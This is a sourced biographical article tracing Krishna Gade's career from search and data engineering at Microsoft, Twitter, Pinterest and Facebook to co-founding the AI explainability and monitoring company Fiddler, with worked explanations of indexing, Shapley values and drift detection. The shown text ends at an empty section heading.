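# Krishna Gade: from search engineer to co-founder of Fiddler AI

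## Education and search engineering at Microsoft and Twitter, to 2013

Krishna Gade is a software engineer who co-founded Fiddler AI in 2018 and is its chief executive. Fiddler sells software that explains and monitors the AI models and agents other companies use. In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy it. Gade previously worked on search engines, data systems and a news feed at Microsoft, Twitter, Pinterest and Facebook. His career is relevant to AI oversight because he helped build systems that choose what very large numbers of people see, then started a business that checks such systems. In *Building Trust in AI*, an article based on a podcast interview, Gade recalls that AI grew more complex over the years he worked on it, to the point that "it's a black box for humans to understand".

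A search engine keeps an inverted index, a table that lists the documents containing each word, so that it doesn't have to read every document for each query. For the query "harbour fire", the engine fetches the list for each word and keeps the documents that appear on both. Thousands may match, so a ranking model, a program usually learned from data, scores them to decide which the user sees first. Busch, Gade and colleagues explain in *Earlybird*, their late 2011 paper on Twitter's search engine, that large engines tend to rank twice. A quick, crude score picks out candidates, then a slower model, usually a learned one, reorders them using more detailed evidence, such as how close together the query's words appear.

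When a model learns its scoring from data, no engineer has written down the rule it follows, so people need explainability, the ability to say which inputs or steps led an AI system to a given output. For a refused loan, an explanation might state how much the applicant's income and existing debts each counted. Observability means recording and analysing what a running system does, so that people can find out what went wrong and where. Engineers had long done this for ordinary software. Models need something more, because a broken server usually returns an error, whereas a model given unfamiliar data keeps returning answers, and more of them are wrong.

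### Minnesota and the search for blocks

The Org's *Krishna Gade*, an entry in an online directory of company staff, lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from Acharya Nagarjuna University, in India, and a master's in computer science from the University of Minnesota. The entry is weak evidence for the first degree, but Gade also gave Minnesota as his affiliation on a 2004 paper he wrote with Jianyong Wang and George Karypis for KDD, a leading data mining conference. YesPress' *Krishna Gade*, an admiring online profile, dates the end of his master's to the same year and gives his research subject as document clustering, the sorting of documents into groups by content.

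The 2004 paper starts from a table of transactions and items. In a shop, each transaction is a basket and the items are products; in a text collection, the transactions can be documents and the items words. For any set of items, the transactions that contain all of them form a solid block in the table. *Modeling and Mining Optimal Patterns using Dynamic CSP*, a paper on such searches, defines the set's area as the number of transactions times the number of items, which is the simplest measure of the block. Gade, Wang and Karypis wanted to find all the sets whose blocks pass a threshold the user chooses. In a table of documents and words, a large block is a group of documents with a shared vocabulary, so the problem is close to document clustering.

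The number of possible sets doubles with every item in the table, and no computer can go through them all once there are more than a few dozen items. Algorithms that look only for frequent sets can prune the search. Adding an item to a set never raises the number of transactions that contain the whole set, so once a set is too rare, the algorithm can discard it along with every larger set that includes it. Pruning this way does not work for block size, as an example with invented numbers shows.

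| Items in the set | Transactions containing all of them | Size of the block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |

Suppose the user asks for blocks of at least 22. The pair of items fails, but the algorithm can't discard every set that contains the pair, because the set of three passes. It also can't assume that a passing set will still pass as it grows, because the set of four fails. Gade, Wang and Karypis called such constraints "tough", meaning that the measure can both rise and fall as items are added to the set, and that no ordering of the items prevents this.

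An algorithm can estimate an upper limit on the value that any larger set could reach. Zhang (2016), in a later paper on the same family of problems, sets out the general principle that if even this limit is too low, the algorithm can drop all the larger sets at once. In the illustration, if none of the ten baskets holds more than five products, no set that includes the first pair can make a block bigger than 50, so a user who wants blocks of 60 loses nothing when the algorithm skips all those sets. The lower the limit an algorithm can prove, the more sets it can skip, and most of the ingenuity in this field goes into proving low limits.

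The three authors built their pruning methods into an algorithm, CBMiner, which reports only closed sets. A set is closed if adding any other item loses at least one transaction. Little is lost by leaving out the other sets, because a set that can gain an item without losing a transaction is always part of a larger block. In their tests, CBMiner returned fewer results than the standard algorithms for frequent closed sets and could be at least ten times faster. Some of the gain comes from CBMiner's narrower task, since the older algorithms had no block threshold to prune with and had to list every frequent set.

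### Microsoft, 2004 to 2009

According to YesPress, Gade worked on Microsoft's search engine from 2004 to 2009. The engine was called MSN Search and then Live Search until Microsoft renamed it Bing in 2009. The profile credits him with work on measuring index quality, static rank (the score a page has before anyone types a query), web spam and query suggestions. AI Infra Summit's *Krishna Gade*, a speaker biography for a conference in September 2026, mentions only search ranking. Patents support and provide dates for the work on static rank, web spam and query suggestions, but not the work on index quality.

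The earliest, from October 2006, concerns ranking. Search engines treated a link from one site to another as a vote, which worked while registering a site cost money and effort. Crumb, Gade and colleagues (2008) observed in *Ranking Domains Using Domain Maturity* that the price had since collapsed and that some registrars offered free trials of thirty to sixty days, so spammers could collect many sites and link them to one another. They proposed weighting each vote by the age of the linking site. In one version, a site counts as mature after more than a year of registration without expiring or changing hands, and a younger site can pass on only the standing it has received from mature ones.

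A year later Gade was one of seven inventors, among them the mathematician Jennifer Chayes and the computer scientist John Hopcroft, of a more ambitious approach to the same problem. Microsoft filed the patent application in September 2007. *Spam score propagation for web spam detection* (Chayes, Borgs and colleagues, 2013) looks for spam using only the links between sites, because processing the text of every page takes a lot of computing time and it may be useful to assess a page before fetching its text. The method starts at one site and follows incoming links backwards to find the sites that contribute most of its rank. It then counts the links leading out of this group and divides them by the group's size. A low ratio suggests spam, because sites in a spammer's link farm link mostly to each other, while a group that grew naturally links to many other sites. If people have already labelled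 some sites as spam, the method can also give a worse score to sites that link to many of them, and it repeats the calculation to spread scores through the network.

Two more patents deal with search queries. *Related search queries for a webpage and their applications* (Gade, Aaleti and colleagues, 2012) reverses the usual search by letting a user enter a web page and receive related queries. Gade is the first of five inventors on the application, filed in March 2007. *Generating query suggestions from semantic relationships in content* (Agrawal and Gade, 2011), filed in June 2008 with a single co-inventor, describes a method that collects names from a body of documents, counts how often two of them occur within a set number of words of each other, and stores the strongest pairs in an index. Someone who searches an academic database for an author could then get a suggestion for a topic that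 often appears near the author's name.

Patent Leaderboard's *Krishna Gade*, a compilation of patent records, lists four Microsoft patents under his name, and Patent Leaderboard's *Krishna Chaitanya Gade* lists two more, on web spam, under the longer form of his name. All six have co-inventors. The patents show what he worked on and with whom, but they don't prove that the live search engine ever used the methods.

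### Earlybird

Gade joined Twitter in 2010, according to YesPress. The site's search still ran on technology from Summize, a start-up that Twitter had bought in July 2008, with the index in MySQL, a general-purpose database. In 2008 this system took in 20 tweets and answered 200 queries a second. By October 2010 it averaged 1,000 tweets and 12,000 queries a second and had become hard to scale further. Twitter replaced it that month with a new engine, Earlybird, and announced the change in a blog post that credits nine engineers, including Gade, with implementing it. They had started about six months earlier with Lucene, an open-source search library, and rewritten much of how it holds an index in memory.

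Twitter needed a different kind of index from the one a conventional web search engine uses. A web search engine can gather pages, build an index from the whole batch, and replace the old index all at once. No one reads an index while a program is changing it, and a delay of hours or even days may be tolerable. People who search Twitter want to know what is happening at that moment. Busch and colleagues note that tweets arrive in sudden bursts when news breaks and that users expect to find them within seconds. That leaves no time to assemble a batch, so the engine has to write to the index and read from it at the same time. Recency also matters more than in web search, so the engine should reach the newest tweets first.

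Each Earlybird server divides its tweets into segments, twelve of them at the time of the paper, with about 8.4 million tweets in each. New tweets go into one open segment until it is full, and the other segments can't be changed. Within the open segment, every word has a list of the tweets that contain it. Each entry in the list is a 32-bit number, in which 24 bits identify the tweet and 8 give the word's position in it, which was enough when tweets had at most 140 characters. The server adds new entries at the end of the list and reads backwards from there, so the latest tweets come first. The usual methods of compressing such lists only allow reading forwards, so the open segment stays uncompressed. When the segment is full, the server makes a compressed copy in the background, less than half the size, and deletes the original.

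A few words occur in a huge number of tweets and most words in hardly any, so reserving the same amount of memory for every word's list would not work well. Earlybird gives a new word room for two entries. When those fill up, it adds a slice of 16 places, then one of 128, and after that slices of 2,048, with a pointer from each slice to the one before. This wastes little space on rare words and keeps the lists for common words from breaking into thousands of fragments.

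Searches must also be able to read a list safely while it changes. Earlybird allows only one thread, a single line of execution, to write to the open segment, but many others can read it. Each tweet has a higher number than the one before, and a counter holds the number of the last tweet the writer has finished. Suppose the counter stands at 500 and the writer is halfway through tweet 501, having entered "harbour" but not yet "fire". A search that starts now reads the counter first and ignores any entry above 500, so it never uses a partly entered tweet. A reader that sees the new counter must also see all the changes that came before it, which processors do not ordinarily guarantee between threads. The engineers marked the counter with a Java keyword that forces this guarantee. This slows the system far less than making readers wait whenever the writer is busy.

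Busch and colleagues report that in autumn 2011 the service handled over two billion queries a day, with an average delay of 50 milliseconds, and that a tweet usually became searchable within ten seconds. A full server, an ordinary machine with 144 million tweets in memory, answered about 5,000 queries a second, 95 per cent of them within 120 milliseconds. In a stress test under heavy query load, a server could index 7,000 tweets a second before delays grew too long. Users were then posting over 250 million tweets a day, or roughly 2,900 a second, so one server could have indexed Twitter's average flow. These are Twitter's own measurements, but the paper describes the design in enough detail for another engineer to judge whether they are plausible. Twitter later reduced the time before a tweet became searchable to one second, according to a company account linked by Willison (2020) in *26th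 June 2020*.

### Blender, personal results and Storm

The front end, which receives queries and returns pages of results, was still the old one. It ran a fixed number of processes, and each was idle until the servers behind it replied. In April 2011 the team replaced it with Blender, a Java server that works out which requests depend on which. In Twitter's example, a query needs six services. Blender calls two of them together, then three more that need the first results, and then the sixth, without keeping a thread idle between calls. Before the launch, the slowest five per cent of searches took at least 800 milliseconds. Afterwards, that threshold fell to 250 milliseconds, and each machine could handle ten times as many requests. Fourteen engineers worked on Blender, again including Gade.

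With both halves in place, the team could change what people saw, and weeks later Twitter introduced personalised search. It filtered out tweets that few people had responded to and ranked the rest for each user. Each query now carried a compressed record of the accounts the searcher followed, and Earlybird gave weight to tweets from those accounts and factored in how often others had retweeted a message. Previously, the same query had returned the same tweets to everyone, newest first, so anyone could see why a tweet ranked where it did. Results could now differ between users, who had no way to see why. The search team had grown from three engineers to fifteen since 2008, and the launch credits list 25 people.

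Gade also co-wrote *Storm@Twitter*, a 2014 paper with thirteen authors about software for processing data as a continuous stream. A batch system might count the day's hashtags overnight, whereas Storm runs each new tweet through a programmer's chain of steps as it arrives, so the count is always up to date. YesPress credits Gade with building streaming infrastructure on Storm, which the programmer Nathan Marz had created. Colyer, in *Twitter Heron*, summarises a 2015 paper in which Twitter's engineers reported that they had replaced Storm with Heron.

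None of these papers and posts identifies which parts of Earlybird or Blender Gade wrote. He is second of the six authors on the Earlybird paper, and Patent Leaderboard lists eight Twitter patents with his name. Two cover the search infrastructure, and the others cover suggesting queries as a user types and finding content through tweets. His rank is less certain. According to YesPress, he led the teams for web search and real-time search from 2010 to 2013, and according to AI Infra Summit, he led data and machine learning teams. But the Earlybird paper thanks three managers of the search product by name, and he is not one of them. He most likely worked as an engineer on the 2010 and 2011 rebuilding and led teams afterwards, before he left for Pinterest in 2013.

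## Data systems at Pinterest and News Feed engineering at Facebook, 2013 to 2018

Pinterest lets users save images that link to web pages, called Pins, to themed boards, and recommends more Pins based on what they save. Gade was an engineering manager there in early 2015, and an undated speaker biography for the conference Startupfest lists him as head of data engineering. According to that biography, his team was responsible for the infrastructure for storing and processing data, the calculation of daily business metrics, the A/B testing framework and a few user-facing products. An A/B test shows different versions of a product to randomly assigned groups of users and compares how the groups behave.

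All of this depended on recording what users did. Gade described how Pinterest handled these records in an interview with Zicari, *Powering Big Data at Pinterest* (April 2015). A program called Singer ran on every web server and sent records of clicks, searches and saved Pins to Kafka, an open-source system that carries streams of messages between programs. A second program, Secor, copied the messages to S3, Amazon's storage service. Pinterest then loaded them into Hadoop clusters, which split large jobs among many computers. Nightly jobs on these clusters produced the company's metrics and prepared data for search and recommendations.

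Pinterest wrote Secor because S3 was then only "eventually consistent", meaning that for a while after one program had saved a file, another might not find it. A job that read too early could miss records without raising an error. Secor was meant to get every message into storage despite this, but Gade still listed S3's inconsistency among the year's problems for the Hadoop jobs that read the data. In a later Pinterest account published by Confluent, a company that sells Kafka services, Singer still sends the logs to Kafka, but a different program copies them to S3.

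Gade told Zicari that Pinterest was storing and processing "tens of petabytes" daily. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, and it is unclear whether the company processed that much every day or held that much in total. According to The Org, a directory, his team's batch-processing system could scale to hundreds of petabytes. The directory is the only source for this figure, which is the system's capacity rather than its actual load. *Genji* (Sundaramurthy and Cho, 2017), a conference talk given after Gade had left, describes Pinterest's data as "petabyte scale", which is too vague to settle the matter.

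### From nightly jobs to live experiments

Gade told Zicari that if Pinterest relied only on nightly batch jobs, it would know little about a new user, Pin or trend for a day or two. He had led the team that ran Storm at Twitter, and Pinterest had begun to use Storm too. But he chose to try Spark, another data-processing system, for a new real-time pipeline because Pinterest already used Spark for machine learning and he wanted fewer technologies to maintain.

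In the prototype, a Spark program took each newly saved Pin from Kafka, added its location and category, and stored the result in MemSQL, a database that analysts could query in the standard language, SQL. A map-like display showed which American cities the activity came from. In a February 2015 press release, the database's maker, also called MemSQL, quoted Gade as saying that Pinterest could "instantly deliver unique and relevant content". He was more cautious with Zicari two months later, calling the pipeline an experiment in its early days. He hoped it would handle hundreds of thousands of events a second within weeks.

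Pinterest did put the same combination of Spark and MemSQL into regular use, for checking A/B tests. Gade said in 2015 that Pinterest tried every change on a small share of users first and had hundreds of tests running at any time. The metrics for each test arrived the next day, so a mistake in setting one up wasted at least a day, and checking the correction took another. *Monitoring A/B Experiments In Real Time*, an undated post by Xiao on Pinterest's engineering blog, describes a dashboard that calculated the main figures every hour and could produce the latest hour's figures on request.

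Many of the faults the dashboard caught were simple. An engineer might forget to switch a test on, or the software might record people who saw the new version as belonging to the group that saw the old one. Two groups meant to be equal might differ in size, which makes any comparison between them suspect. Engineers could also check that a test had expanded as intended. After they raised a group from 1 to 5 per cent of users, about five times as many new people should join it each hour. If an important metric fell sharply, they could stop the test the same day. When Xiao wrote, the dashboard had been running for more than six months.

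Gade later said in an interview for James Le's podcast *Datacast* that "we built an A/B testing framework" from the ground up, but the credit belongs to a wider group. Xiao credits the dashboard to six main contributors, who do not include Gade, and the rest of the data engineering team. The data scientist Andrea Burbank had led A/B testing at Pinterest for 18 months when she gave a talk on the platform's development. Gade most likely contributed as manager of the team that built and ran the infrastructure. He also told Le that Pinalytics, the team's tool for turning queries into regular reports, later influenced the reporting features in Fiddler's product.

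### Why News Feed was hard to explain

In 2016 Gade moved to Facebook, partly to escape a long commute. He managed a new team that built tools for the engineers working on News Feed, the stream of posts users see when they open Facebook. The system gathers posts from a user's friends, groups and pages, and ranking models predict how likely the user is to respond to each one, for example by commenting or sharing. The system then combines the predictions for each post into a score and orders the posts by score.

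Gade told Le that Facebook's models had been fairly simple in 2012, when News Feed used logistic regression. This kind of model gives each input a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. Suppose it adds 1.2 because a close friend wrote the post and 0.4 because the post has a photo, then subtracts 0.9 because the post is two days old. The total of 0.7 converts to a 67 per cent chance of a response. Anyone can tell from the weights that the friendship mattered most.

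By Gade's account, Facebook had moved within four years to groups of large models working together, including neural networks. A neural network combines its inputs through many layers of calculation, so the effect of the photo may depend on who posted it, how old the post is and what the user did last week. No single number in the model represents that effect. Engineers could still measure whether the new models predicted responses better, but they could no longer tell from a model's numbers why it made a particular prediction.

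The model was also only one possible source of problems. A strange post at the top of a feed might be due to faulty data, an outdated copy of a model or a badly configured experiment that affected only some users. Other companies had similar trouble. Qiu and Qian write in *Relevance Debugging and Explaining at LinkedIn* that the complexity of LinkedIn's system made it hard for its engineers to understand the models' predictions. LinkedIn also built debugging tools, one for search and one for its feed, which makes Gade's description of the problem at Facebook more credible.

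### The feed debugger

Facebook's employees complained when their own feeds looked wrong, and Gade told Le that engineers could spend hours tracing the cause of one complaint. His team's first project was therefore a "feed debugger". An intern began it, and it grew into the work of a large team devoted to feed quality. For a given post, an engineer could check for a stale model, a badly set up experiment or bad incoming data. The debugger also showed which inputs had scored higher or lower. This is close to feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs, though Gade did not explain to Le how the tool arrived at its figures.

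A related tool let any employee ask why a post had appeared in their own feed and get an explanation in ordinary language. Employees who disagreed with the choice could file a ticket for the feed quality team to review. Gade recalled that Facebook's chief product officer noticed the tools. Before the tools existed, according to Fiddler's *The Key Role of Explainable AI in the Next Decade*, his team could not quickly answer an executive who asked why a particular ad had appeared. The team also built software for analysing A/B tests, and dashboards that showed the results to News Feed's leaders when they decided whether to launch a change. Gade had done similar work at Pinterest.

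The political setting made such questions more urgent. In *Why investors are backing this former Facebook manager's 'explainable A.I.' startup*, Vanian (2021) reports that Gade recalled starting on News Feed while Facebook faced criticism over propaganda and fake news before the 2016 American election. Staff wanted to know why certain posts had spread so widely. Gade told Le that the tools improved the quality of the feed "for a period of time", but he gave no measurements. Vanian observed that Facebook still had problems with disinformation, and Gade replied that the issue went "beyond technology" and also involved product, community and policy.

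### Who built "Why am I seeing this?"

Gade led the team that built Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" feature, according to biographies published by Data Council, a conference organiser, and TWIML, a podcast. In *AI Explains AI*, an article on Nvidia's blog, Martin says the same but calls the feature "Why am I seeing this post?", the name of the version Facebook released to the public. YesPress goes further, calling it "the feature he built" and saying it affected billions of users.

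Facebook announced the public version on Sunday 31 March 2019, as KTVU's *Facebook now explains why you saw a post on the News Feed* (2019) reported the next day. Gade had left to found Fiddler the year before. Sethuraman (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This?*, the announcement, explained that a user could open a menu on a post and see how it had reached the feed, for instance because a friend had written it or because it came from a group the user had joined. The feature also listed what generally had the most influence on the order of posts:

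- how often the user interacted with the person, page or group behind them
- how often the user interacted with that type of post, such as videos or photos
- how popular the posts shared by the people, pages and groups the user followed were

Participants in Facebook's research had said that explanations were not enough without a way to act on them, so the feature included shortcuts for unfollowing an account or moving it up the feed. Users learned much less from it than engineers could from the debugger, which showed the state of the models, data and experiments behind a single post. Facebook later extended the feature to some posts from accounts a user did not follow, as it explained in *More Control and Context in News Feed* (2021). In June 2023 its parent company, Meta, planned a further expansion and announced 22 "system cards" describing how AI ranks content on Facebook and Instagram,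 according to Fortune (2023).

Ramya Sethuraman, a product manager, signed the 2019 announcement. Facebook's companion post, *More Clarity, More Control* (2019), introduces a video in which she and the researcher Laura Rivera discuss what they learned while designing the feature. Neither post mentions Gade, but this is weak evidence against his involvement because neither lists any engineers, whereas Twitter's posts about its search engine had named whole teams.

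Another of his claims, that the tool was the industry's first large-scale explainability tool, is harder to reconcile with the dates. Sethuraman notes that Facebook had launched "Why am I seeing this ad?" in 2014, two years before Gade arrived. It told users how their demographic details, interests and website visits had led to an ad. The 2019 feature was new in a narrower sense, as the first to put information about how ranking works into the Facebook app itself.

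Gade has often described his role more modestly than the biographies do. He told AIM Research, in *Unlocking AI for All*, that he "contributed to" tools like "Why Am I Seeing This?". In a trade article from about 2020, republished as InApps' *Fiddler Drills into the Decisions Behind AI Decision-Making* (2022), he said that debugging tools grew into a cross-company effort and eventually led to a version for users. He gave Le the same order of events, with employees first and the public later. Reporters who interviewed him also wrote mainly about internal tools. Business Insider described him in 2019 as part of a team that helped Facebook's staff understand the News Feed algorithm, and Vanian wrote about tools for Facebook's developers. These reports agree, but they all draw on Gade, so they do not independently confirm his account.

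His biography for an O'Reilly conference on 25 to 28 March 2019, days before the public launch, does not mention the feature. He may have been unable to discuss a product that Facebook had yet to release, or the feature may have become worth mentioning only once people had heard of it. On the available evidence, Gade managed a team that built internal tools for explaining News Feed, and one of them had the same purpose as the later public feature. How much of its design or code Facebook reused is unknown. The credit his biographies give him is reasonable if it refers to the employees' tool, but excessive if readers take it to refer to the version released in 2019.

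### The decision to start a company

Gade told SiliconANGLE in *Fiddler Labs CEO Krishna Gade revamps AI models for trust and transparency* (2021) that as a student in India he admired technology founders but had no ambition to become one. By the time he was at Facebook, he wanted to start a business that sold software to other companies, and he told Le that he was waiting for a problem that would justify the risk. Explaining complex models appealed to him because it was technically hard and he thought making AI trustworthy would directly benefit society. He also thought companies would pay for it, since executives were as uneasy about their companies' models as the developers were.

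He told SiliconANGLE that many products helped developers build AI quickly and accurately, but he knew of none that helped a company judge how far to trust a model once it was in use. Unlike Facebook, most banks and insurers could not assign their own engineers to the problem. According to Fiddler, the success of the internal tools led him to ask "why not everyone else?" These reasons come from a chief executive selling a product, but they are consistent with his work since Pinterest, which was mostly building tools for other engineers and analysts.

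Gade has also recalled that engineers, when asked about an AI system's behaviour, would shrug and say they didn't know, "it's just the model". He considered that answer the problem to solve, because a company that did not understand its models could harm both its own business and society. The remark appears without a date on Qwoted, a site that connects journalists with experts. He does not name the company where the engineers worked, so it may not be about Facebook.

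## Founding Fiddler and explaining models to businesses, 2018 to 2022

Gade and Amit Paka founded the company, then named Fiddler Labs, in October 2018, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fiddler Labs raises $10.2M to develop its artificial intelligence engine* (2019). Paka had been Gade's classmate at Minnesota and his colleague at Microsoft. Gade told Le he wanted a partner whom he already trusted and who had started companies before. Paka had started two, Parable and Flockish, and sold them to Samsung and eBay, according to his profile on Wellfound, a recruitment site. At Samsung he worked on shopping apps and, Martin reports, saw how poorly people understood the models that recommended products. He ran Fiddler's product side for about three years before moving to operations.

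YesPress and the Employbl directory entry *Fiddler Labs* both list Manoj Cheenath as a third founder, but announcements by Gade and his investors mention only Paka as co-founder. Fiddler had three people in 2018, so Cheenath may have been on the original team without the title of founder.

Fiddler may not have been Gade's first attempt at a company. In *Our Investment in Fiddler Labs*, an investor at Haystack Ventures recalls that in early 2018 he was about to back a start-up when its two founders split up, and that one of them later returned with a new idea. He does not name them, but he next mentions Gade and "his new co-founder".

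Gade explained in Fiddler's *How Explainable AI Keeps Decision-Making Algorithms Understandable, Efficient, and Trustworthy* that the company was named after its first feature, which let people "fiddle" with a model's inputs and watch the output change. He often flew to New York to show early versions to financial firms, his main market, and asked for their time and advice before asking for money. One early customer he could name was Hired, a job site whose neural networks matched candidates with recruiters. Hired's staff had no clear way to tell why a model had rejected someone. Gade said Fiddler was helping them fix defects and treat candidates of different genders and ethnicities equitably, but he gave no figures.

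### Funding to 2021

Lightspeed Venture Partners dates its seed investment to 2018 and explained it in *Fiddler Labs and the Future of AI* (February 2019). It expected companies to hand many human decisions to models, and it backed Fiddler to build an "explainable AI engine" that would show how those models worked. YesPress puts the round at $3 million, which fits the $13.2 million total that MarTech Series reported after the next round raised $10.2 million. Haystack and Bloomberg Beta also invested. No source names a lead investor. But the Haystack investor, who was also a venture partner at Lightspeed, says he wrote a term sheet and negotiated the valuation, which is usually the lead's job.

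Lightspeed and Lux Capital led the $10.2 million Series A, which Fiddler announced on 24 September 2019. The money was for developing the engine. Gade wrote on Fiddler's blog that he was hiring engineers and business staff, and that Fiddler already had customers among large companies and start-ups. But Global Venturing reported that the company would not announce a launch date for its product until early 2020, so these customers were probably testing early versions.

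On 17 June 2021 Fiddler announced a $32 million Series B led by Insight Partners. The earlier investors also invested, as did Lockheed Martin and Amazon's Alexa Fund. Insight's George Mathew told Vanian, who reported the round, that Fiddler belonged to a new wave of companies making AI tools for businesses outside the technology industry. IBM, Microsoft and Google already sold similar tools and had more customers. By December Fiddler had 52 employees, and Gade told SiliconANGLE that he hoped to triple its staff, customers and revenue within a year.

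### Dividing a loan score among its inputs

Fiddler's explanations relied on feature attribution. For a loan application, the software repeatedly changed inputs such as the applicant's income or the amount requested, and recorded how the score changed. The effect of one input could depend on the others, as with the neural networks behind News Feed.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, deal with this by averaging. The software adds the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. It then repeats this for every other possible order. An input's Shapley value is the average change it caused across all the orders.

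Suppose a model uses income and debt to score how likely an applicant is to repay. The score is 0.50 with neither input, 0.70 with income alone, 0.40 with debt alone and 0.65 with both. Either income or debt can be added first.

| Order | Change when income arrives | Change when debt arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 | 0.65 − 0.70 = −0.05 |
| Debt, then income | 0.65 − 0.40 = +0.25 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
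| Average (Shapley value) | +0.225 | −0.075 |

Income raised the score by 0.225 and debt lowered it by 0.075. Together they account for the whole change of 0.15, from 0.50 to 0.65. The general formula for an input i is:

φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of inputs that came before i, and v(S) is the score the model gives with only those inputs. Shapley's method is the only one with all four of these properties: the shares always add up to the total change, an input that never changes the score gets nothing, inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares, and when two payoffs are added, so are the shares.

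The calculation grows quickly. Ten inputs can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders, so software usually estimates the average from a random sample.

A more serious problem is how to treat an input as absent. Most models cannot score an application with the income left blank, so the software fills the gap with values from other applicants. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) showed how much the explanation depends on which applicants' values are used. Both worked at Fiddler, and Ankur Taly had earlier helped create integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method for neural networks.

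They invented a hiring model for a removals company that recommended every man and no woman. Its two inputs were whether the applicant was male and whether they were good at lifting, but only the first affected the result. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, gave the two inputs equal credit in its original form. To measure the effect of lifting ability alone, it filled in the applicant's sex from other good lifters, who were all men in the data, so the score went up. When the researchers drew the missing values from all applicants instead, sex received all the credit. Anyone who relied on the first explanation could have missed that the model chose by sex alone.

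Merrick and Taly found a subtler effect in a model trained on data from Lending Club, an online lender, to predict which borrowers would default. They looked at a high-income borrower whom the model would reject. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio seemed to have almost no effect. When they compared the borrower only with accepted applicants, all three counted against the borrower, though the number of recently opened accounts counted more. Both results are correct, but the second better answers the question a rejected applicant is likely to ask.

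The researchers advised users to choose the comparison group deliberately and to report a margin of error. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, a sample of 100 comparisons put the effect of the time of day between −36 and +15 rentals. With the full test data, the range narrowed to 0 to about 5.

### Detecting drift

A model can become less accurate after a company starts using it, because the world no longer resembles the data it was trained on. A lender may wait months to find out whether its borrowers repay, so it needs an earlier sign that its model is getting worse. Fiddler's software recorded a model's inputs and outputs, compared them with the training data, and could send an alert when they diverged.

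Gade demonstrated this in an interview with the venture investor Turck (2022), using a model that predicted which customers would leave a company. Drift had stayed near zero and then risen sharply. The software attributed 68 per cent of the rise to one input, the number of products each customer used. Most customers in the training data had one or two products, but many of the new ones had three or four.

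There are several ways to measure such a shift. Suppose 90 per cent of customers in the training data had one or two products, and only 60 per cent do now. Restoring the old pattern would mean moving 30 per cent of customers from one group to the other, and that share is one measure of drift. A company might set an alert for when it reaches 10 per cent.

Gade then compared the states and found that the unusual customers were concentrated in Hawaii, where the model was also much less accurate. The software could not determine whether this was a fault in the data or a real change in the business. The company's staff would have to find out, and retrain the model if the change was real. Checking accuracy was important because drift does not always do harm. A model may remain accurate for new kinds of customers, or it may fail when the inputs look normal but no longer predict the same outcome.

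Images and text are harder to monitor because a model turns them into long lists of numbers that people can't interpret. Fiddler's method sorted the lists from the training data into clusters and checked whether new data fell into the clusters in the same proportions. If a model trained mostly on pictures of cats began to receive pictures of dogs, the proportions would change.

Gade told Turck how a simple mistake led a lender to refuse nearly every loan for 24 hours. The lender's engineers had divided an amount by 100 before storing it, so the model was trained on the smaller figures, but the live system sent it the undivided amounts. Gade knew of the case from a LinkedIn post, not from his own customers. He also often cited the pandemic, when shopping and employment changed so suddenly that models trained on earlier data stopped working well.

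He called this combination of monitoring and explanation "model performance management" and compared it to cruise control, which checks a car's speed and adjusts the engine. But Gade told Le that people still had to interpret the alerts and make the corrections. He hoped to automate more of this work.

### Answering for a model's decisions

Gade argued that a company should be able to explain a model's important decisions about people. In a September 2021 podcast summarised by Fiddler, he said that showing someone the wrong advertisement does little harm, but rejecting a loan is different. He told Business Insider that companies increasingly saw AI as a business risk and would need to be open with customers and regulators.

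Explanations could also reveal that a model was right for the wrong reason. In his Series A post, Gade described a model that appeared to detect cancer in chest X-rays. Highlighting the parts of the image that had influenced the result showed that the model had relied on a radiologist's pen marks.

Gade believed companies were responsible for what their models did. On the podcast, he and the host, Dan Turchin, discussed people's duty to monitor machines and their responsibility for the decisions machines make. He pointed to banks as an example to follow. There, the team that builds a model must report on its data, inputs and outputs to a separate risk team, which can ask for changes before approving it. This procedure doesn't establish who should compensate a person the model treats unfairly. Gade told Le that the reports could take months and that Fiddler could make them faster.

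His most academic contribution in these years was a tutorial at KDD, the conference where he had published in 2004. In *Explainable AI in Industry*, Gade, Geyik, Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Varun Mithal and Taly (2019) called explainability a prerequisite for trust in high-stakes fields such as healthcare. They covered case studies in lending, hiring and fraud detection, and acknowledged that researchers still had to agree on what explainability meant and how to measure the quality of an explanation.

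### Bias and regulation

In *Fiddler Labs aims to remove artificial intelligence bias inequities* (2021), a SiliconANGLE interview that Fiddler sponsored, Gade warned of a "dystopian world" in which AI served some people very well and left others out. He described two main causes. The training data might include too few people from some groups, or an input might stand in for a characteristic the model was not supposed to use. An American zip code, for instance, can reveal a good deal about a person's race.

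He advised companies to test a model on different groups, and on combinations of groups, before using it. For example, a lender might approve half of all men, half of all women and half of the applicants from each of two ethnic groups, yet approve 70 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women in one ethnic group, and the reverse in the other. Separate checks by sex and ethnicity would not reveal these differences. Companies may lack the data for such tests, and Gade conceded to Vanian that it was harder to check for racial bias when records did not include race.

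His favourite example was the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs. In 2019 some couples complained that husbands had been given far higher credit limits than their wives, and customer service staff could not explain why. Gade put the gap at ten times in some interviews and twenty in another. The case supports his argument about explanations better than his argument about bias, because New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Gade was still citing the card as an example of bias in 2022.

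In December 2021, Gade told SiliconANGLE, "AI regulations will become more and more common, and I think they should be." He said some companies would ignore the risks until they became a problem, and that rules would make them act sooner. He had met regulators in Washington and worked with FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, on the use of explanation tools in finance. He also had a commercial interest in regulation, since a legal duty to explain decisions would create customers for Fiddler.

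Gade sometimes described existing law too broadly. In the Series A post, he wrote that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gave people a right to an explanation of "any automated decision". The GDPR's main rule on automated decisions covers only those that are made without human involvement and have legal or similarly serious effects.

### Simpler models and misleading explanations

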